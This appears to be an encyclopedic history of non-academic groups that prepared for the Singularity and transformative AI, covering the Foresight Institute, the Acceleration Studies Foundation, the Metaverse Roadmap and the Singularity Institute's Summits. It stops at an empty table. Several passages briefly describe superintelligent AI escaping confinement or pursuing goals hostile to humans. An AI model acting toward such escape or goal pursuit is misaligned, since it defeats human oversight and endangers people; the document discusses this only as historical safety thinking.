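# Organisations outside universities that planned for the Singularity and transformative AI

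## The idea of the Singularity and the groups that planned for it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which something more intelligent than humans, in most versions artificial intelligence (AI), drives technological change beyond human prediction or control. Since the 1980s, several organisations outside universities have tried to prepare business leaders, officials and the public for the Singularity, or for the less dramatic prospect of machines that match people at most intellectual work. They include small nonprofits with roots in futurist circles, such as the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute; Singularity University, a company that trains executives; the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists; RAND, a policy research organisation; and the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed stories about how the next few years of AI might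 go.

These groups did not all have the same event in mind. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about the confusion and separated three schools of thought: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's long-term future, cites a tally of nine overlapping theories, but Yudkowsky's three are enough to follow what the planners did.

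### Accelerating change

The best-known advocate of accelerating change is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and later a co-founder of Singularity University. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. People tend to expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few did, which he called the "intuitive linear" view and thought badly wrong. He described the Singularity as a period when change becomes so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In a later book he dated it to the mid-2040s.

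Kurzweil claims more than steady exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at fixed intervals. He plotted the speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote. If two technologies both start at 1, and one doubles every three years, it reaches 64 after 18 years. If the other doubles every three years for six years, then every two years for six, then every year for six, it reaches 2,048 in the same time.

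| Years elapsed | Steady doubling time (3 years) | Shrinking doubling time (3, then 2, then 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 16 | 32 |
| 18 | 64 | 2,048 |

The two are identical for the first six years, so a planner with only those years of data cannot tell which one they are seeing. By year 18, the two differ by a factor of 32.

Kurzweil also offered a simple model of why the rate should rise. In it, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to the computing that people do. This gives ordinary exponential growth, dW/dt = kW. He then added N, the money spent on computing, which he assumed also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = kN(t)W, so the growth rate rises with spending. The acceleration in the model therefore comes from the assumed growth in spending. If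 N stops growing, W grows exponentially at a constant rate.

Critics dispute the shape of the curve. Many technologies follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology but expects a new one to take over each time. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil drew on, thinks the whole history of progress may be one large S-curve and that we are in the middle of it. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from the record to date who is right. Fisher and Severini point out that one of Modis's own forecasts was too low. He fitted an S-curve to early internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States now stands near 92%. They also cite economists who estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, which is hard to reconcile with returns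 accelerating in every field.

### The event horizon

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, named the Singularity. He first wrote about it in print in a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry quotes. He said that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He saw this partly as a problem for fiction writers, because a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

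Vinge (1993) made the fuller case a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he had meant ordinary progress, not the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered central to the idea.

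Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to explain why superhuman intelligence would block prediction. To know where Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess as well as it does, and to know what a superhuman mind will do, you would have to be at least as clever as it is. This argument doesn't rule out predicting outcomes, because even a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can predict with some confidence that it will win. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, similarly replied that we can make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity, just as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole even though it is difficult to see past its horizon.

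### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

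Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvements to lead to further improvements, but it does not show whether each one will lead, on average, to more than one other. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on that average. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in total, counting the first, and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117.

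Later writers have tried to separate the loop into its parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that expands chip production. Software has the shortest delays because developers only have to train a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. If software alone can sustain an explosion, people may have very little time to react once it starts.

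### Why the choice of meaning matters to a planner

The three ideas are easy to confuse, and their modest forms support one another. Yudkowsky objected to combining the strong forms. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to make predictions about 2099 assumes that nothing superhuman will have happened by then to break the trend or make the future impossible to predict.

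A company director who believes in smooth acceleration can estimate from existing trends when a technology will become affordable, then invest ahead of her competitors and retrain her staff. Kurzweil applied similar reasoning to the stock market in January 2001, writing that share prices should triple if investors understood exponential growth, which would add $40 trillion to markets then worth about $20 trillion. He expected this view to prevail gradually over several years. American share prices fell that year and the next, so even a correct long-run curve is a poor guide to when to buy.

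If the Singularity is an event horizon, there is much less room to plan, at least for what lies beyond it. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that another gets there first. He also doubted that people could safely confine a machine that thinks far faster than they do. He thought they still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right way to use it might not be clear. He favoured more work on tools that amplify human intelligence. He also considered that the Singularity might never happen. The sign of that would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

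If Good was right, most of the useful work has to happen before the intelligence explosion begins. Before anyone builds the machine, researchers would need to know how to keep it under control, and governments would need to decide who may build it and under what conditions. This reasoning underlies much of AI safety research, the technical and theoretical work on making AI systems do what people intend without causing serious harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, added that even a moderately small probability of an explosion would justify the effort. The work is difficult because the people doing it cannot yet examine the machine they are preparing for.

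Predicted dates are a weak point for all of these planners. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, observed that since the 1940s forecasters had tended to put human-level machines about twenty years away, and that the predicted date had moved later by about a year each year. He suggested that two decades is close enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, and that it may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. Organisations that depend on donations or ticket sales have an obvious incentive to predict such dates.

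### Newer terms: AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Bostrom also explained why he would not use the word "singularity". People had used it in too many senses, and it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". The reputation was not new. As early as 1994 a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was writing about enthusiasm for the Singularity as if it were an illness. Yudkowsky grumbled in 2007 about people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and come away thinking that the whole subject was a religion for nerds. A group that wanted a hearing from officials or from mainstream scientists had good reason to find other words, and three terms now do most of the work:

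- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Definitions vary on how many kinds, and on whether the standard is an average person or an expert.
- **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. It is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine.
- **Transformative AI** is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

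The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it to explain which kind of AI the organisation cared about as a funder. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry points out that the term describes AI's effect on the world, whereas AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do. A collection of narrow systems could therefore be transformative even if none of them were generally intelligent.

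Bostrom cites estimates of such changes by the economist Robin Hanson, who put the doubling time of the world economy at 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial ones. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double about every two weeks. Few readers of the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" picture growth that fast, and its sponsors knew this. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them vague about how much change would count.

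New vocabulary does not necessarily mean new assumptions. Fisher and Severini argue that Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves but relied on surveys of AI experts, many of whom may have formed their expectations under the influence of Singularity thinking. They do not demonstrate this influence, but their point about continuity is fair. The old word also remains in use, and in 2026 some technology executives said that the Singularity had already begun.

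### Where the first groups came from

Several of the early planners knew one another through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, its liveliest branch was the extropians, a mostly American circle who believed strongly in progress and individual liberty. They had a magazine, *Extropy*, and an email list on which programmers, economists and science-fiction writers argued about life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

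Extropians did not agree about the Singularity. An old extropian FAQ defined it as the moment when technology advances fastest, just before it begins to slow. That is the midpoint of an S-curve, and nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil meant. In September 1998, members of the extropian mailing list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's version, and a selection of their posts survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney began by asking whether human beings could understand "posthumans" at all. Hanson wrote four of the fifteen selected posts. Vinge himself joined in, as did Yudkowsky, who would soon help to start an institute devoted to the subject. Anyone with an argument could take part, whatever their credentials, but no one had to check anything before posting it.

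"Non-academic" here describes organisations whose business is not awarding degrees and which have no duty to publish through peer review, the system in which other specialists vet a paper before a journal prints it. The line is blurred, since Good held a post at Trinity College, Oxford, Vinge taught at a state university, and Bostrom ran an Oxford institute and published with the university's press. RAND has a graduate school that awards doctorates, though its exercises for officials are separate from that work.

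### The planning tools

Five methods recur in these groups' work. A conference gathers people to hear and argue over ideas. It can build a network quickly but often produces little that anyone can test later. A roadmap lists the steps towards a technology in order, usually with dates, so that funders and engineers can see what has to come first. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future that planners use to test their plans, and it need not be a forecast. In a tabletop game, people play decision-makers facing a scripted crisis, which can show where nobody knows who is in charge.

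Roadmaps work best when trends are smooth, because they depend on predicting what comes next. Scenarios and games require less foresight, since a plan that fails in a plausible crisis needs work whether or not that crisis ever happens. The reliability of a survey depends on which experts are asked. In the polls of AI researchers that Bostrom used, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and people who attend a meeting on machine intelligence are likely to take the prospect seriously already.

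## The Foresight Institute and the Acceleration Studies Foundation

Two small Californian nonprofits were among the first to take these ideas to technologists, investors and, less often, officials. The Foresight Institute began in 1986 by focusing only on nanotechnology, and tried to agree on rules for it before anyone could build it. The Acceleration Studies Foundation grew out of a website that the futurist John Smart started in 1999. It studied technological change in general, and mainly produced a series of conferences and a roadmap.

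### Rules for a technology that did not exist

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that machines the size of molecules would one day build products atom by atom, which he called molecular manufacturing. He expected very cheap computers and new kinds of medicine to follow. He also warned that a machine able to copy itself from ordinary materials might spread out of control. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year. In the book, Drexler explained that such a group should start early because he thought breakthroughs would eventually force the subject on the public, and people would cope better if by then "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out".

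The Foresight Institute's method was to pick a powerful technology well in advance, bring together the people most likely to build it, and get them to write down how they ought to behave. In June 1992, Drexler told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore that molecular manufacturing could make industry much cleaner.

The clearest product of the method was a set of safety guidelines, which came out of a workshop that the institute ran in Monterey, California, in February 1999 with a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), presented the first public version. The central rule was that nobody should build a machine that could copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment. A designer could comply by making the machine depend on an ingredient that does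 not occur in nature, so that any machine that escaped would soon be unable to make more.

People likely to build the technology helped write these rules, including two senior scientists from Zyvex, one of the first nanotechnology companies. Ralph Merkle worked at Zyvex and advised the institute. Compliance was voluntary. Zyvex's chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, expected professional ethics to lead developers to comply, but he also wanted grant-making agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the rules before funding advanced work. Merkle opposed any pause in research because he thought democracies had to keep ahead of secret programmes in undemocratic states. Vinge had made a similar argument about attempts to prevent the Singularity.

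Governments took up nanotechnology, though not quite the kind Drexler had in mind. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme, in January 2000, and most of the federal money went to materials, electronics and medicine at very small scales. Forrest and Peterson (2010), in *The Foresight Institute*, list input to that programme and contributions to technical standards among the institute's accomplishments, though Peterson co-founded it. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work because chemistry does not let a mechanical arm place atoms at will, and the two debated this in print in 2003. A National Research Council committee studied the question for Congress and concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve.

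Nobody has yet built a self-replicating assembler, so the guidelines' central rule has never applied to anything. Regulators have instead focused on the possible toxicity of the tiny particles that manufacturers put in products such as sunscreen.

Organisers can use a workshop like the one in Monterey to find out what the likely builders would accept, while those builders still have little to lose by agreeing. They cannot learn from it whether the technology will arrive, what form it will take, or whether a company with a valuable product would keep a promise it made when it had nothing to sell. In 2000 the institute itself thought the full development of nanotechnology was decades away, which left plenty of time to discuss the rules but no way to check whether they were any good.

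### The institute turns to AGI

From 2017 the Foresight Institute applied a similar approach to AGI. It held a workshop that year on timeframes and policy and another in 2018 on coordination among the great powers, and published a report from each. By then several well-funded companies were already competing to build more general AI, so the 2018 meeting focused more on how rivals might avoid racing one another than on how to design a safe device. Researchers at such a meeting can propose terms for cooperation, but they cannot commit anyone to them unless they speak for a government or a company.

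The Foresight Institute has since become a funder as well as a host. The mission statement in its *About* lists grants, prizes and fellowships alongside events, and the institute's staff includes a manager for an AI "node", or local hub, in Berlin.

### From SingularityWatch to the Accelerating Change conferences

John Smart's site, SingularityWatch.com, was the first to explore accelerating change across all disciplines, according to his profile on the website Edge (*John Smart*). The nonprofit that followed was first called the Institute for Accelerating Change. It announced its present name, the Acceleration Studies Foundation, in a February 2005 newsletter (Acceleration Studies Foundation, 2005).

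The Acceleration Studies Foundation held three conferences, all at Stanford University, though Stanford did not organise them. The dates and themes below come from the foundation's *Accelerating Change*.

| Dates | Theme | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 September 2003 | Exploring the future of accelerating change | About 270 |
| 5–7 November 2004 | Physical space, virtual space and interface | 310 |
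| 16–18 September 2005 | AI and intelligence amplification | Advertised as 300 to 350 |

Only the 2004 figure is a count made after the event. The Acceleration Studies Foundation (2004) reported 42 speakers and 310 participants, 35 of them from the press. It said this was about 40 more than the year before, and the 2003 estimate is based on that statement.

In a press release for the first conference, Smart said that "Accelerating change is a fact" and that not enough people understood how enormous a fact it was (Institute for Accelerating Change, 2003). But the organisers also asked a biologist, Michael Denton, and a philosopher, Ilkka Tuomi, to criticise the keynote, which Kurzweil gave by video link. Drexler spoke too, as did Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who discussed how awareness of acceleration should affect funding decisions. A version of the announcement circulated on a mailing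 list for Singularity enthusiasts under the title *The World's First Singularity Conference*. In it the organisers promised a dinner at which tables of eight would choose from 20 to 30 "Challenge Questions". These ranged well beyond superhuman intelligence, and one was about what global IT services meant for small businesses.

The Acceleration Studies Foundation later stated its case more modestly. In *ASF Governance, Change Leaders, and Workgroups*, it conceded that the formal study of accelerating change was "at best a 'para-science'", a point it credited to Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis. It also said it wanted advisers who doubted the acceleration as well as those who believed in it.

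Money was tight, and in July 2004 the organisers told their readers that the second conference would go ahead that year only if 70 people committed to attend within the week (Acceleration Studies Foundation (2004)). They deliberately kept tickets cheap, charging $350 for early registration when comparable technology conferences charged $1,000 or more, and also relied on sponsors. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Sponsors Directory* (2004) lists the business software company SAP as the lead sponsor in 2004, followed by Jurvetson's firm, Draper Fisher Jurvetson. Mark Finnern, who co-produced the conference in his spare time, worked for SAP, and Shai Agassi, an SAP executive, was among the speakers. Finnern (2004) admitted that his post on SAP's own blog site, *Shai Agassi Keynote*, was "a shameless promotion of the event".

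By 2005 sponsors could buy time on stage at published prices. The top package in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Sponsorship Benefits* (2005) cost $25,000 and entitled a company to 45 to 60 minutes. A $12,000 package came with 20 to 40 minutes and a $6,000 one with 15 to 30. The foundation had marked one $25,000 package, one $12,000 package and all seven $6,000 packages as sold. At list prices these nine brought in $79,000, and they entitled the buyers to roughly three to five hours of the programme. An attendee therefore could not assume that the organisers had chosen a speaker because they thought the ideas were the best available, though the sponsors' talks were not necessarily bad.

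The 2005 conference came closest to the subject of machine intelligence. The speakers included Vinge, Kurzweil, Peter Norvig of Google and the investor Peter Thiel, and Kurzweil planned to give signed advance copies of *The Singularity Is Near* to the first 250 people. In his talk, Vinge said the Singularity might come through either a soft or a hard takeoff. According to his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), a soft takeoff takes years, and people may not even agree on when it began or ended, while a hard takeoff happens much faster. Udell (2005), another of the speakers, wrote in the report *Accelerating Change 2005* that a soft takeoff, unlike a hard one, gives humanity a chance to adjust. In its preview of the event, *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005), KurzweilAI had promised strategies for avoiding a hard takeoff.

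The Acceleration Studies Foundation involved far fewer officials than executives. According to its *AC2004 Sponsorship Opportunities* (2004), the organisers planned to mail brochures for the 2004 event to more than 5,000 senior executives in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation hoped to recruit 100 people to each of ten advisory boards, but its business board reached twelve. The board meant to improve the American government's response to accelerating change had three members. Only one of them, the chief scientist of a NASA research centre, held a federal post.

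The conferences introduced people to one another and spread ideas, partly through recordings that anyone could download. The organisers did not ask the audience to settle whether change was accelerating, and the conferences produced no set of dated claims to check later. The foundation held none after 2005, and the next large forum was the Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford in 2006.

### The Metaverse Roadmap

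The foundation then produced a forecast that could be checked, the Metaverse Roadmap, which tried to foresee the "3D web" ten and twenty years ahead. The word "metaverse" comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, where it means an immersive virtual world. In their 2007 overview, *Metaverse Roadmap*, Smart, Cascio and Paffendorf widened the term to cover any merging of physical and virtual space. They saw the metaverse as one consequence of exponential growth in computing. They also thought that virtual worlds would be a safe place to test autonomous machines, and that personal recording devices, combined with AGI, might help to join human and machine minds.

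Sponsors paid for the project, which cost roughly $100,000. It began with a summit at SRI International, a research institute in California, on 5 and 6 May 2006. Attendance was by invitation (Nova, 2006, *Metaverse Roadmap*). Smart and colleagues list 40 attendees, though they put the number of summit experts at 50. Many of the 40 worked for companies that made virtual worlds or online games, including Linden Lab, which made the best known of them, Second Life. Several were journalists who covered such worlds, and a few were academics. None is listed with a government post. Jerry Paffendorf, one of the three authors, was also "futurist in residence" at the Electric Sheep Company, which built projects inside virtual worlds for clients.

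These people had reason to be optimistic. In 2004 Philip Rosedale, the head of Linden Lab, had predicted that Second Life would have a million users within three years. By the time of the summit, users were trading about $5 million of goods and services a month, according to notes on a Rosedale talk quoted by one of the attendees (Koster (2006), in *Metaverse Roadmap roundup*). A year later the roadmap reported two million active users and $1.5 million of transactions a day, or about $45 million a month. If the two trading figures measure the same thing, the economy had grown ninefold in a year, though nobody could tell from these numbers where the growth would level off.

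#### How two axes became four scenarios

The scenarios were built with a method common among professional futurists. The planner picks two important uncertainties, draws each as a line between two extremes, and crosses the lines to make four boxes. Each box becomes the setting for a story.

The first axis ran from augmentation (technology that adds information or control to the real world) to simulation (technology that models a world of its own). The second ran from intimate technology, which concerns the user's identity and actions, to external technology, which concerns the user's surroundings.

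| | Augmentation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Intimate** | Lifelogging: devices record what a person sees and does | Virtual worlds: people meet, trade and work as avatars |
| **External** | Augmented reality: information appears over a view of the street | Mirror worlds: detailed digital models of the real Earth |

A product's place in the grid depends on whether it simulates a world or adds to real life, and whether it is about the user or the world around them. Google Earth is a mirror world because it is a simulation and is external, modelling the world around the user. A running shoe that logs its owner's workouts belongs under lifelogging because it adds a record to real life and is about the owner.

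The method usually works because the boxes exclude one another. A company that plans for cheap oil and open borders can ask what would happen if oil were expensive and borders closed. The roadmap's axes instead sort kinds of technology, and all four kinds can flourish at once. The roadmap acknowledged that all four were already emerging, and Cascio (2007), in *Metaverse Roadmap Report*, called them four perspectives on the metaverse, not four separate worlds. The grid was therefore a good way to broaden a discussion of the 3D web beyond Second Life, but it gave planners no contrasting futures to test a plan against. The document was not quite a roadmap either, because it left timelines for the technology to a later edition.

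#### What the experts forecast for 2016

The dated predictions came from a survey of 22 questions. Thirty of the summit experts answered at least some of them, and between about 90 and 136 visitors to the project's website answered the same questions. The survey came with no rules for judging the answers later, so the verdicts in the last column are broad.

| Forecast for 2016 | Experts | Website visitors | Outcome |
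|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile users worldwide with always-on broadband | 81% | 79% | Too high: about half of mobile subscriptions |
| American households with interactive internet television or video | 71% | 73% | Roughly right |
| Internet users in richer countries who use a 3D avatar every week outside games | 50% | 52% | Far too high |
| Share of online group work done in 3D with voice | 47% | 53% | Far too high |
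| Americans aged 13–30 who show friends live 3D images from a wearable camera every month | 29% | 36% | Far too high |
| Americans aged 13–30 who use lifelogging for significant parts of their lives | 24% | 32% | Depends on the definition |

The lifelogging forecast is hard to score because the authors counted photo-sharing sites and running trackers as early examples. The forecast was too low by that broad definition, but hardly anyone took up lifelogging if it requires continuous recording.

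The experts agreed most strongly with the statement that a leading web company would, within five years, launch a 3D world in which users could legally own what they made. Google opened a 3D chat service, Lively, in July 2008, but it had no such property rights, and Google closed it at the end of the year.

The last question asked how many hours a week a typical young American would spend in 3D environments for each of eight purposes. The experts' average answers add up to about 42 hours, roughly the hours of a full-time job, and the website visitors' to about 56. Some of these hours could overlap, since a person can earn money and socialise at the same time. Each answer looks plausible by itself (10.5 hours for socialising, 3.4 for navigation), but the survey did not ask respondents to make the total fit into a week.

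The *Metaverse Roadmap*'s narrative predictions did better than its survey. It predicted that people would search for nearby shops on location-aware phones and see advertisements based on where they were, and this became routine. It also predicted that people would see augmented reality mainly through phones and car screens in the near term, and that full virtual reality would remain a niche for entertainment and training. Both predictions held in 2016, when millions of people played the augmented reality phone game *Pokémon Go*. The paper picked mirror worlds as the "dark horse" that might matter most to existing organisations, which was a good call, since many businesses now depend on digital maps. But it also pictured residents of an American town in 2012 sending avatars round a 3D model of the local bars to decide where to spend the evening, and people used their phones for this instead.

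Some of the roadmap's predictions were unfalsifiable. For example, it predicted that radio that adapted to the listener's location might be a multi-billion-dollar industry by 2016, or might be a white elephant. It cited earlier research showing that even the best long-range technology forecasts come true only about half the time, and left readers to judge which of its own forecasts were correct. Julian Lombardi, who had attended the summit, wrote that he was "a bit skeptical" about the value of trying to roadmap the future of science and technology at all (Lombardi, 2007).

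The survey's forecasts about connections and bandwidth were roughly right or moderately too high, while those that required people to change how they worked and socialised were wrong by a wide margin. The survey could show what a group of enthusiasts believed in 2006. The website visitors' answers were not a good check on the experts' answers, because people who find and fill in a survey on a metaverse website are likely to be enthusiasts too.

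Alongside its main forecast for virtual worlds, the roadmap included a limited version in which they played a role like that of television or the games console, and most of daily life went on without them. According to the roadmap, this version came mainly from participants who were not technologists, and who expected cultural conservatism and cost to get in the way. It was still the more accurate forecast when the roadmap's twenty-year horizon ended in 2025, even though Facebook had by then renamed itself Meta and spent tens of billions of dollars on the idea.

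## The Singularity Institute and the Singularity Summits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Unlike the founders of the two earlier nonprofits, he wanted to bring about the Singularity himself.

### A plan to reach the Singularity by 2010

Yudkowsky (1999) had already explained how he would do it in a long web document, *The Plan to Singularity*. It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, dates he meant as deadlines rather than forecasts. Like the founders of the Foresight Institute, he took Drexler's molecular machines seriously. He thought a war fought with them was the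 most likely cause of human extinction, so he wanted superhuman AI to arrive first.

Yudkowsky worked out the steps in reverse, starting from seed AI and asking what would have to exist just before it. In the order in which people would carry them out, the main steps were:

1. Write Flare, a new programming language that would make complicated programs easier to extend.
2. Release Aicore, a free framework for AI that volunteers would improve, as they had improved the Linux operating system. Programmers would add a module for each subject, such as chess or cash flow.
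3. Persuade companies to use Aicore to write and debug software more cheaply. Computing then made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so the savings could pay for a whole AI industry.
4. Use that industry's improvements to build the seed AI, and rent a supercomputer to run it.

A nonprofit would coordinate the work, with one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff later. Yudkowsky hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of it. He wanted the project to stay free of political interference and off television, but doubted that it would. If governments tried to regulate AI, he was prepared to evade the rules by moving the project to Australia or China, or by letting programmers contribute anonymously.

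Very little of this happened. After the institute opened, Yudkowsky added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete, because a small private team might be able to build the seed AI without an industry behind it. No one had built one by 2010. He was right that programming would become a major commercial use of AI, but it took about twenty years and came from neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, which work very differently from his hand-designed modules. Planning backwards from a goal can produce a list of steps that would be enough if they all worked, but it doesn't show whether any of them will. Flare had no finished design at the time.

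### From building AI to making it safe

In the original plan, the seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky assumed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would work out what was right, but he abandoned this assumption over the next few years. Intelligence helps a system achieve its goals, whatever they are, so making a system more intelligent gives it no reason to adopt better ones. People value only a tiny fraction of possible outcomes. If the designers don't choose its goals with great care, a superintelligence will probably pursue something that has no place for us.

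The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want, and it published its first long treatment of the idea in 2001. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The following year the institute moved to Silicon Valley and made the risks of AI its main concern.

After the change of aim, the Institute's staff still hoped to build a superhuman AI, or at least to supply the theory to whoever did. They believed that somebody would build one eventually, and that the best protection was for a careful team to do it first. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had wanted to build AI before anyone developed nanotechnology, now wanted to build it before careless developers did.

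### The seven Summits

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the Singularity Summit in 2006, and Thiel helped pay for it. Several people from the earlier forums came, including Smart, Drexler and Peterson, who spoke at the first summit.

| Year | Place | Speakers listed | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford University | 14 | Nick Bostrom; the environmentalist Bill McKibben |
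| 2007 | San Francisco | 20 | Peter Norvig of Google; the roboticist Rodney Brooks |
| 2008 | San Jose | 17 | Vernor Vinge; Justin Rattner of Intel |
| 2009 | New York | 24 | The philosopher David Chalmers; Robin Hanson |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 19 | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of DeepMind; Irene Pepperberg, who studied parrots |
| 2011 | New York | 25 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype; the quiz champion Ken Jennings |
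| 2012 | San Francisco | 20 | The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker |

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at the Summit at about 1,000, roughly three times that of the largest Accelerating Change conference. It described the Summit as "beginning to yield a profit", which suggests that earlier Summits had not made money. The managers could not have known precisely, since they began tracking costs only after hiring an administrator, Amy Willey, in December 2009.

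*The Singularity Wars*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong soon after the last of these Summits, describes them as the institute's main publicity device, because well-known people made the institute look serious by agreeing to appear. It also calls the event "always off-topic", since speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them and only the occasional member of staff discussed the intelligence explosion.

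The speaker lists support part of this. Kurzweil, whose view of the Singularity differed from the institute's, spoke at all seven Summits, while Yudkowsky spoke at five. In 2012 about eight of the 20 speakers worked on AI or were known for writing about its long-term effects. The others included an animal scientist, a science journalist and a specialist in sharing medical data. But "always" is too strong, because in 2007 at least 12 of the 20 speakers met the same AI criterion, including Steve Omohundro, who was studying how a self-improving AI would behave. The programme seems to have broadened as the audience grew. Experts on AI do not necessarily talk about making it safe, so even the 2007 figure is an upper estimate of how much of the programme covered the institute's own subject.

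Besides publicity, the Singularity Institute expected the Summits to raise money and occasionally to attract researchers. It named Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who had gone on to do relevant work. Chalmers is the strongest example, since he spoke in 2009 and published a long philosophical article on the Singularity the next year. *The Singularity*, his later reply to commentators, acknowledges 26 contributions to a symposium on that article. Omohundro was already working on the subject when he spoke, so his work is weaker evidence that the Summits attracted researchers. Tallinn, who became an important donor to AI safety research, said in an interview with GiveWell (2011) that the Summit was valuable as a place to discuss and spread these ideas.

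The Summits also helped people who wanted to build AI. Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 event to meet Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. The organisers feared careless AI development, but their event helped fund a company that became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. Whether this made the world safer depends partly on how careful DeepMind has been compared with whoever would otherwise have led the field.

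### What the 2011 plan promised

By 2011 the institute was running a conference, supporting LessWrong, teaching courses on clear thinking and doing a little research. That August it published a plan with three goals: solve research problems in Friendly AI, attract people and money, and run the organisation better. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April, became executive director in November and took charge of most of the work.

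Most of the results up to May 2012 in the table below come from the institute's own account of its progress. Muehlhauser posted this list in the comments under Karnofsky's critique of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

| Goal | Planned action | Result |
|---|---|---|
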